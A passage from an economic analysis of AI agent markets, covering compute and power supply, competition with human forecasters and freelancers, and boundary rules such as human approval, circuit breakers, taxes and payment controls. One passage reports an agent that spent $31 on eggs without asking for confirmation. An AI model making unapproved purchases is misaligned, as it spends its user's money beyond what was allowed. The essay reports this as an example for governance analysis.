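Giving agents a fixed set of machines would separate the two markets most completely. Suppose the operator leases 1,000 of the 100,000 processors in a region, and agents bid for time on them in credits. The lease adds 1% to demand and raises the outside price by about 3.3%. But if agents later want twice as much computing, only the price in credits rises, because the number of machines and the maximum power they can draw stay the same. Hospitals and universities could similarly protect themselves by reserving machines that agents can't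 use.

A fixed set of machines protects other users of computing power only if agents can't run elsewhere. When time on the operator's machines gets expensive, an owner has a reason to run the agent on a rented server or an office computer and connect over the internet. The operator can restrict agents that it hosts, but can't easily tell where an agent connecting from outside is running. A quota on each agent's processor-hours has the same weakness. A regulator could enforce a quota on whole data centres by reading their meters, but that would also limit every other use of those data centres, including medical research.

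Separate electricity supplies are more practical, and American regulators are already arguing about them. Joseph Bowring, the president of PJM's market monitor, wants data centres to contract for their own power plants. For those that can't, PJM would buy capacity in separate auctions under 15-year contracts, according to Utility Dive. This would help other customers most if the power came from new plants, because data centres that bought the output of existing plants would leave less for everyone else. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged in March 2026 to protect consumers from price rises caused by their data centres, but Bowring says they can't keep that promise under PJM's current rules.

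Progress has been slow. In July, PJM's board proposed an extra auction and a plan to curtail data centres' electricity use (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). The federal regulator, concerned about who would pay, approved only part of the auction plan, and PJM delayed the auction in September (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In November, the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next regular auction too, until it had removed data centres from the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

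Supplying data centres from their own power plants would protect households from most of the rise in capacity prices, but not from every effect on energy costs, because the data centres would still compete with other buyers for turbines, transformers and fuel. It would not affect the price of memory.

Congestion charges would make computing or electricity more expensive when it is scarce. They suit agents because an agent can compare prices every minute and many of its tasks can wait until midnight. A charge on all users could hurt the laboratory as much as the shortage does, unless the government or grid operator returned the money to customers.

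Data centres on the PJM grid might save money by switching off at busy times. At $325 per megawatt per day, capacity for a 10-megawatt data centre costs about $1.2 million a year. If the data centre held about 7,000 H100s and rented them at $2.74 an hour each, it would earn that much in roughly 60 hours. An owner who could avoid the whole capacity charge by shutting down for 20 hours a year would save more than the lost rent, provided customers accepted the interruptions. Agents writing timber forecasts could probably accept them more easily than a hospital could.

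## Competition with human producers

For a human analyst who sells timber forecasts for $900, competing with AI agents that charge $300 is like competing with cheap imports. Economists have studied such imports for two centuries and found that trade can make both countries richer, even if one of them is better at producing everything, but that people who lose their customers to imports may not recover for many years.

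### Comparative advantage

Suppose an agent on one rented machine and a human analyst can both write forecasts and interview timber suppliers. In a day, each can do one of the following:

| | Forecasts | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agent on one machine | 20 | 20 |
| Analyst | 1 | 4 |

The agent is better than the analyst at both forecasts and interviews. In the time each needs for one interview, the agent could write a whole forecast, while the analyst could write only a quarter of one. If the analyst does four interviews instead of her one forecast, the agent can do four fewer interviews and write four more forecasts. Together they then produce three more forecasts and the same number of interviews. Economists say the analyst has a comparative advantage in interviews, because she gives up less forecasting than the agent does for each one.

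The agent needs the analyst's help only because its machine is busy. If its owner can rent more machines for $100 a day, an agent can supply interviews for $5 each, and nobody will pay the analyst much more than $20 for a day's work. She still earns more than the $5 she would get for writing a forecast. She can use comparative advantage to choose the better job, but it doesn't guarantee that the job pays enough to live on.

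### What sets the ceiling

The most a human producer can be paid depends on the cost of usable AI work, which can be much higher than the cost of computing. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting on a test of whether its code was good enough to add to real software projects. At maximum effort it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at a cheaper setting.

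Suppose half of the $6.72 attempts succeed, and a programmer who earns $50 an hour takes half an hour to check each one. A usable piece of code then costs about $63, of which $50 is for checking. An employer might pay a person up to $63 for the same code if it needed no checking, and less if it did. Cheaper checking would therefore reduce the most an employer would pay a person by more than cheaper computing would.

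AI can't yet do all of this checking. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge that approved 17.9% of the freelance projects done by GPT-5.5, while human judges approved 6.3%. An agent market that released payments based on such a judge's approvals would pay for a lot of bad work.

### Wages in the long run

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out where this leads if AI can eventually do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, the wage of a worker who competes with AI settles at

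*W* = *A* × *C*

where *C* is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work that the person can do, and *A* is the value of what a unit of computing power produces. Replacing the analyst takes a fifth of a machine's day, which is worth $20. If machines became scarce and their rent doubled, she could earn $40.

Comparative advantage won't reserve the interviews for people if agents keep adding machines and every forecast needs an interview. The agents could write ever more forecasts, but the number of analysts would limit the number of interviews, so agents would have to start doing interviews too. Their costs would then set the price of interviews. Restrepo calls such essential work a bottleneck and expects AI to take on all of it. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as hospitality or live performance, but their pay would still be below the cost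 of replacing them, because otherwise firms would replace them.

Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as before AI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce inputs. If wages fell below that level, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The argument fails if workers also need land or energy, because the AI economy would compete for those too, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

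Even if wages did not fall, they would shrink as a share of income. If all human work is worth 10 units of computing power and machines supply another 90, workers receive at most 10% of income. If machines supply 990, workers receive at most 1%.

Workers' experience would also depend on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, wages adjust gradually. If firms have plenty of machines but lack the right software, people whose work AI can't yet do may earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when somebody writes that software.

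### A model in which trade stops

In a more pessimistic model, people might get nothing from trading with very capable agents. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) considers two "more powerful" AI agents and two "less capable" humans. A dollar buys more from a powerful agent than from a human, whoever the buyer is, so the powerful agents buy only from themselves or each other.

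Money that people spend with these agents then never comes back. If people start with $1,000 between them and spend a tenth of their remaining money on agents each month, they have $282 after a year and $80 after two. People who care only about the long run will refuse to buy from the agents, so they get no benefit from them.

This result depends on some strong assumptions. Each participant spends fixed shares of its money, the total amount of money never changes, and each seller always provides the same amount per dollar. In a real market, people who were running out of money would cut their prices until the agents found them a bargain. The model also doesn't distinguish between products, so people can't specialise in interviews. Cai and colleagues plan to add different products and a changing money supply in future work.

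In the model, when only two parties trade, each must get at least twice as much for its dollar from the other as it could get by producing for itself, or it has reason to stop buying from the other. A party that buys only from itself while the other keeps buying from it ends up with all the money, which is twice what each holds on average if both spend everything on each other. Ordinary trade doesn't need such large gains, so the condition reflects the model's fixed spending rules more than how people and agents would behave.

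Agents in the report market pay for computing and send their profits to their owners, so most of the money returns to people. The model would fit better if agents owned themselves and could get everything they needed from one another.

### How much paid work AI can do

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measures how often AI can complete freelance projects well enough to satisfy a client. It covers 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compared the AI's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

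The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the best score was about 16%, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) asked whether people's comparative advantage could expand as fast as AI's abilities. Some of the progress up to July came from improvements in how the systems were run, such as adding a second agent to criticise the first one's work. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

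A client may still lose money by trying AI first. Suppose an attempt costs $50 in computing, and the client hires a freelancer for $200 if it fails. At a 16% success rate, the average project costs $218, more than hiring the freelancer directly. At 41.3%, it costs $167. But the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5, an earlier model, up to $150 per project. At $150 an attempt, trying AI first would lose money on a $200 project even at the higher success rate, though it would save about $110 on a $633 project, the average in the index. The index's own measure of savings, "autoflation", leaves out the cost of failed attempts.

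Taking on longer projects does little to protect freelancers from AI competition. The Center for AI Safety found that AI was no less likely to succeed at work that takes people longer. AI still fails at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music, and finishes some long coding jobs in minutes.

The index leaves out physical work and projects that require talking to a client, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can replace 41.3% of freelancers. Employers may also have higher standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

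Doing one task faster may also do little to increase what a firm sells. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads didn't rise to match. Programmers still have to review the code and decide what is worth building, and users have limited time for new software.

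### Freelancers and young workers

Studies of freelance platforms come closest to measuring what happens when a cheap new supplier enters a market. They compare freelancers whose work AI can do with those whose work it can't, before and after a major AI release.

In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in fields more exposed to AI got about 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less. Having a strong record did not protect freelancers from these losses. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that within eight months of the release, job postings for writing and coding had fallen 21% relative to postings for manual-intensive work.

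These comparisons may understate the losses if displaced writers bid for other work and push down pay there too. They may also overstate the losses, because a client who stops posting jobs on one platform could be hiring people elsewhere.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the American payroll company ADP and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to those in less exposed occupations, after accounting for firm-wide changes. Older workers in the same occupations fared much better. Young workers may be easier to replace because they do more routine work, but firms may also have cut entry-level hiring for other reasons, such as overhiring during the pandemic.

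Not all payroll evidence shows such losses. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that average effects on pay and hours were close to zero. They studied 11 exposed occupations and did not focus on the youngest workers, so both results could be right.

The AI systems in all four studies were much weaker than today's. They mostly answered people's requests and didn't trade with one another, so the studies are evidence about AI in general rather than about trade between AI agents.

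### Calm totals and local losses

National figures show no sign of mass displacement. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, although hiring had stalled. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is about 5,000 a month. Even if none of the laid-off workers had found new work, they would add only about 0.12 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

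The count may be too high, because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because they can replace people without mentioning AI. It also misses graduates whom nobody hired and freelancers who lost clients. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centres has added 319,000 jobs above the usual trend, but unemployed copywriters will get few of these jobs.

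Chinese imports severely hurt some local economies in the United States even while national unemployment was low, averaging 4.6% in 2007 after years of rapid import growth. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas whose industries competed with these imports, such as furniture-making towns, with areas whose industries did not. They used China's exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of China's growing capacity from changes in American demand. In *The China Shock* (2016), they report that wages and employment in the exposed areas stayed low for at least a decade.

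Many people in those areas neither moved away nor found similar work in other industries, and government payments replaced only a small part of their lost income. Competition from agents could cause similar losses, but they might be harder to see because translators and illustrators are spread across many places. Researchers would need to follow occupations as well as places.

### What trade between agents adds

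Most of these losses don't depend on agent trade. Suppose 100 analysts charge prices spread evenly between $200 and $1,200 for a forecast. A single AI system that charges $400 undercuts 80 of them. If trade with other agents lowers its price to $300, the system undercuts 90, so trade causes 10 of the 90 losses. But if the system would have to charge $1,000 without trade, it would undercut only 20 analysts, and trade would cause the other 70 losses.

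The best evidence on how much trade helps comes from *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), which simulated a market of 25 agents built on five AI models. Each agent had instructions and tools for one field, such as coding or finance. Agents received tasks, took bids from one another, chose a contractor and decided how much to pay after seeing the work. For comparison, the researchers had the same agents do all their own tasks.

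Trade raised the surplus per completed task (the value of the work minus the cost of computing) to 1.58 times what agents achieved alone. The surplus per dollar of computing rose almost as much. Some agents came to do mostly contract work and others mostly handed work out, though nobody had assigned these roles.

Trade also had drawbacks. Agents spent so much computing on bidding, choosing and checking that contracts for a single task weren't worthwhile, so the researchers put ten tasks in each contract. Buyers underpaid for 14% of adequate work. When agents could see which model the others used, they traded mainly with agents built on the same model and lost some of the benefit of specialising.

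A firm could get much of the benefit of specialisation without trade. Liu and colleagues didn't allow agents to share their specialised tools, but a company could give one AI system all five sets of tools, or run five specialised agents itself. The critic that improved results on the Remote Labor Index also didn't need a separate owner. Trade adds most when owners have something they won't share, such as private shipping data, and adds less as single models get better at every kind of work. Liu and colleagues' simulation used small, cheap models, so it may overstate how much the best models would gain from trade. It also set the value of each task by a formula, so it can't show how far prices would fall for human customers.

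Trading with agents can also help human producers. If the analyst can buy shipping data from an agent for $40 instead of spending two days collecting it, she may be able to cut her price to $500 and keep some customers. A boundary that kept her out of the agents' data market would make her less competitive.

### Buyers and people whom agents hire

Cheap imports benefit the people who buy them. Suppose 10 firms a month used to buy forecasts from analysts at $900 each, and 30 firms now buy imported ones at $300. The original buyers save a total of $6,000 a month. If the new buyers value a forecast at $600 on average, they gain another $6,000. The analysts lose $9,000 in sales. If they can earn $4,000 from other work in the same time, they are $5,000 worse off. The buyers could compensate the analysts in full and still be $7,000 ahead, but they have no reason to do so unless a tax requires it.

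Agents may also hire people for work they can't do themselves. The writing agent might pay someone $25 an hour to visit a port and count the waiting ships. If each forecast needs two hours of this work, the 20 extra forecasts would create $1,000 a month in new pay. That is far less than the analysts lost, and it probably goes to different people. The price of a satellite image might also limit how much agents will pay for a visit. Researchers can't tell from payment records how common such hiring is, because they can't tell from a wallet's address whether its holder is a person.

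### Quotas, taxes and labels

An operator could close this channel completely only by refusing to sell finished work to people and ordinary firms. But the agent market gets its value from those sales. If the furniture chain can't buy a forecast, the writing agent has little reason to buy data or code.

A quota would preserve some of the trade. If agents could sell only five forecasts a month, analysts could keep five customers at $900. But the agents' owners could also charge $900, earning an extra $600 per forecast at the buyers' expense. The other 20 firms would go without forecasts or buy them from a single AI system for $400. The analysts' customers would want the $400 system too, so a quota that applied only to agent markets would protect hardly any analysts.

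Taxes on the agent market's output have the same weakness. A $100 tax would raise the price of its forecasts to $400, which removes the market's advantage over the single system. A higher tax would send buyers to the single system. To protect analysts further, the government would have to tax all AI services or the computing behind them. A 20% tax on computing would raise the analyst's $20 ceiling to $24, but it would also make medical research more expensive.

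Taxes are still better than quotas, because the government can give the revenue to people who lost work. Restrepo suggests paying everyone an income from AI's gains, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. A modest tax that left prices low would raise more money for these payments than one high enough to drive buyers away.

Labels showing whether a person or an AI agent did the work would cost less and let buyers decide. They could help novelists or portrait painters, whose customers may care who did the work, but probably not analysts, whose customers mainly want an accurate forecast. Labeling rules are also hard to enforce. If an agent writes a report and a person spends ten minutes editing it, an inspector can't easily tell from the text who did most of the work.

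### Isolating the effect of agent trade

To measure the effect of trade, researchers need to compare equally capable AI systems, some of which can trade and some of which can't. An operator could randomly choose half of its client firms and let their systems buy from other owners' agents, while the other firms used the same models without trading. Researchers would then compare the two groups' spending on human freelancers. If this spending typically varied by $10,000 a quarter between firms, they would need about 6,300 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a $500 difference. If past spending explained 80% of the variation, about 1,250 firms in each group would be enough.

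That experiment would miss any market-wide fall in freelancers' prices. To detect one, the operator could open trade in some kinds of work several months before others, in random order. A freelance platform could supply data on vacancies, prices and earnings for each kind of work. With the freelancers' consent, researchers could link these data to payroll records to see whether people who lost clients found other jobs. The operator would also need to record whether agents bought each task from another owner or passed it to an agent of the same owner. If vacancies fell just as much in kinds of work where agents couldn't yet trade, the losses would come from AI itself, and rules for agent markets would do little to prevent them.

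## Boundary rules in combination and what they cost

The report market is worth running only because the furniture chain can buy its forecasts. But each sale may take work from a human analyst or bring invented shipping figures into the chain's buying plans. Tomašev and colleagues describe this leakage problem. Besides the approved gateways, human checks and small taxes on interactions mentioned earlier, they propose barriers inside the market, so that an agent that runs code can't directly call one that holds data. They also propose automatic circuit breakers that slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous.

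Imperfect rules can work well together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three rules each miss 10% of harmful events. If the misses are unrelated, only one event in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5% of the events are surges in trading that overwhelm all three rules at once, at least 5% get through, 50 times as many.

### Human approval at high volume

Human approval is the rule most exposed to surges. In *Agents of change*, a speech the Bank of England published in June, Breeden (2026) said it was "unlikely to be realistic" for people to oversee everything agents do. In February, finance and technology experts who advise the Bank also thought human checks might come under growing strain as firms adopt agents (Bank of England, *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

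If people spent ten seconds checking each of the 136.7 million x402 payments that Ling and colleagues examined, the work would take about 1,360 hours a day. At $50 an hour, each check would cost 14 cents, and most x402 payments are for less than ten cents.

Checking finished work is more affordable. If the report market sells $100 million of forecasts a year at $300 each, it sells about 900 a day. Checking each one for ten minutes would cost about $8, or 3% of the price, but that may not be enough time to discover that the shipping data behind a forecast is invented.

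The operator could instead pick one forecast in 50 at random and spend an hour checking it, which costs an average of $1 per forecast. If an hour is enough to expose invented data, a seller whose data went into 100 forecasts would have an 87% chance of getting caught. Random checks can deter fraud, especially if sellers have posted a bond, but they do nothing to stop a sudden crash.

AI overseers could check everything. Tomašev and colleagues consider them critical, but not enough on their own. One reason for caution is that the AI judge approved almost three times as many freelance projects as human judges did.

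### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker gives people time to act. If two badly configured agents are bidding up the price of data, a pause lets the operator's staff switch them off. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to return, although nobody had to approve anything.

Traders may rush to sell before a trading halt begins, a danger economists call the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. Investors can't sell during a halt, so they want to hold fewer shares when it starts. Prices must then fall further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer.

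The best-known example is from China in January 2016. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. On 4 January, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 pm, and the fall reached 7% at 1:33, about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the two halts came at 9:42 and 9:58 am, so the market was open for only about a minute between them. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 1/2016* (2016).

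The regulator's remark doesn't prove that the rule caused the falls, since Chinese shares had already crashed in 2015 without it. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues looked for better evidence in minute-by-minute prices of index futures. Prices jumped suddenly in 1.6% of the minutes they studied under the rule, compared with 0.5% in the ten trading days before it. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the 5% limit. They found no such pattern in another period when the index fell as far but no rule applied.

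That supports a magnet effect, but the 1.6% represents only ten jumps. Jian and colleagues also found that neither ordinary volatility nor the chance of a further fall rose near the limit. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% limits, but the market spent less than ten minutes between them after the halts, so there was little trading to examine.

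American halts seem to have gone better. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and the market never reached the next limit of 13%. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm. The group's members were the exchanges that run the halts, advised by large trading firms. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, however, reports that volatility rose just after trading resumed, but purchases of the worst-hit shares recovered.

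Hui Chen told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the American market would probably have been fine without the halts. Chen's team found that volatility in American index futures rose as prices approached the limit. Chen recommends setting limits in proportion to a market's normal swings and looking for signs of disorderly trading as well as price falls. Proportional limits matter for the report market, where the price of shipping data could easily move 7% on an ordinary morning.

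Tomašev and colleagues would first raise charges or limit requests from the fastest agents, and pause the whole market only if that failed. But agents that notice the first stage may expect a full pause and rush to sell. Tomašev and colleagues would also hide the triggers and change them, so that agents can't stay just below fixed limits. Hiding the triggers might also reduce the rush to sell, though agents could estimate them from past pauses.

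### Taxes on transactions

France's tax on share purchases, introduced in August 2012, gives unusually clear evidence about transaction taxes because it applied only to large French companies. *The Impact of the French Securities Transaction Tax on Market Liquidity* (Capelle-Blancard and Havrylchyk, 2014) compares these companies' shares with those of smaller French companies and foreign companies on the same exchange. Trading in the taxed shares fell, but the tax had no significant effect on their volatility.

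Later studies broadly agree. Eichfelder, Noack and Noth (2022) summarise them as showing a lasting fall in trading of at least 10%, with inconclusive evidence on volatility. One of these studies found that trading fell by 20% in less frequently traded shares, with no significant long-run fall in the most heavily traded ones. Many agent markets would be thinly traded, so a tax might reduce trading there by more than it did on the French stock exchange.

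A tax on each interaction could still reduce spam and wash trading, as the largest x402 facilitator's fee may have done. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging for specific harms. An agent adding material to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the material was already there, and a low fee if the material was new and verifiable. That would discourage clutter without taxing useful trade, but somebody would have to judge which repeated material is useful.

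### How one rule shifts harm to another channel

Traders often respond to a rule by changing how they trade. In *Dodging Robin Hood*, Coelho (2014) studied the French tax and a similar Italian one. Coelho found very large shifts to untaxed assets, other trading platforms and other financial instruments, and very large changes in the timing of trades.

The same could happen in the report market if the operator capped conversion. Earlier, its owners took out $30 million a year. Suppose the operator now limits their withdrawals to $10 million, but still lets agents pay cloud companies in dollars because they can't work without processors. Owners can then take some of their gains as computing for their own projects, or as reports to use or resell:

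| How owners take their gains | No cap, $ millions | With cap, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars withdrawn | 30 | 10 |
| Computing for their own projects | 0 | 10 |
| Reports to use or resell | 0 | 6 |
| Credits left in the market | 0 | 4 |

If people outside spend $2 billion a year on the same kind of computing, the owners' extra $10 million adds about 0.5% to demand. With the short-run elasticities used earlier, the price rises by about 1.6%, and people outside pay the cloud companies about $32 million more. That is more than the $20 million in cash that the cap kept from crossing the boundary. If suppliers had several years to expand, the extra cost would be only about $4 million a year.

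The $6 million of reports consists of 20,000 forecasts at $300 each, and owners who resell them compete with human analysts. The $4 million in credits means owners could lose more in a crash. If the operator responds with a quota on processors, owners have more reason to take reports. If it also forbids resale, they have more reason to sell their accounts privately.

The split in the table is invented, and some owners might leave instead, which would shrink every channel. But the example shows why an operator shouldn't judge a cap only by how much withdrawals fall.

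### The combined cost

Rules that each cost little can add up. Suppose each forecast needs a ten-minute check costing $8, restricted conversion adds $7 to the cost of data and code, and a one-cent tax on each of the agents' 500 messages adds $5. Together, the rules raise the price from $300 to $320.

Customers would probably accept that, because a single AI system working without trade charges $400. But if each check took two hours, the rules would add $112, and the chain would switch to the single system, where none of the boundary's protections apply. The $100 gap between the two prices therefore limits how much the operator can spend on rules, and the limit will shrink if single systems get cheaper. Rules can also cause delays, and a timber forecast may be worthless after a week waiting for approval.

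### Strict platforms and lax rivals

Competition between platforms tightens the limit further. Suppose two platforms each earn $5 million a year with strict rules. If one drops its rules, it attracts most of the customers and earns $8 million, while the other earns $1 million. If both drop them, each earns $4.5 million because crashes become more common. Each platform earns more without rules whatever its rival does, so both drop them and earn less than if both had kept them.

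This collective-action problem underlies Tomašev and colleagues' point that no single actor controls permeability. Even a platform with no rivals might choose rules that are too weak, because it doesn't bear the losses of people outside it.

Safety certificates that let careful agents charge more could help, though they work best for harms that fall on the buyer. The furniture chain might pay extra for a forecast based on verified data, but it has little reason to pay extra to keep a university laboratory's computing cheap.

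Another approach is to regulate the few companies that every platform depends on. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025), who works on payments at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity, makes this case for payment firms. Governments already require banks and card networks to watch for money laundering and block illegal payments. They could also require payment firms to register wallets that agents control, cap the agents' spending, report unusual activity and cut off dangerous agents. Governments could loosen these controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

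Controls at a payment firm work even when an agent ignores its instructions. Denton describes a journalist whose agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A $20 limit enforced by the card network would have stopped the purchase.

For now, agent payments are concentrated enough for this to work. Nearly all x402 payments use Circle's token, and Ling and colleagues identified only 30 facilitators. Agents can hold cryptocurrency outside the banking system, but Denton argues that they still need exchanges to turn it into ordinary money. Denton also argues that even decentralised networks tend to develop a few dominant firms.

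Still, each kind of company sees only part of what agents do. A payment firm can limit withdrawals, but it can't see trades in credits that stay in an operator's database, and it may not know whether a customer or an agent is using an account. A cloud provider can limit access to processors but can't easily tell what they are being used for. A model developer can monitor how customers use its own models, but an agent's owner can run an open model on their own machine instead. Breeden notes that open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones.

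These companies also compete. If Circle refused to serve unregistered agents, the agents could switch to another issuer's token unless the law bound that issuer too. Control points make the collective-action problem easier to solve because fewer companies have to comply. Governments would still need to make the rules compulsory, and preferably agree on them internationally. Relying on a few companies could also strengthen the walled gardens that Breeden wants authorities to avoid.

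### What a trial would have to measure

A trial of a bounded market would need to test rules together as well as separately. With three rules, such as human approval, a circuit breaker and a conversion cap, researchers could run eight small markets, one for each combination of rules switched on or off. They would cause the same failure in each market several times, because crashes can differ by chance.

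For each combination, they would record withdrawals, computing purchases, finished work sold outside and changes in outside prices. The trial would also need these measurements:

- **Approval:** how many planted bad reports reviewers catch when they are busy and when they aren't. About 200 planted reports at each workload would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%.
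- **Circuit breakers:** how much selling speeds up before a pause, with published triggers in some markets and hidden ones in others.
- **Competition:** how many owners leave when they can use a similar market without the rules.
- **Cost:** how many useful trades the rules prevent, and how much delay and expense they add to the rest.

Simulations could rule out some bad designs before any trial with real money. Breeden says the Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations that test which design features of agents lead to herding. But simulated owners have no real savings at risk, so only a trial with some real money could show how hard people would work to get around the rules.
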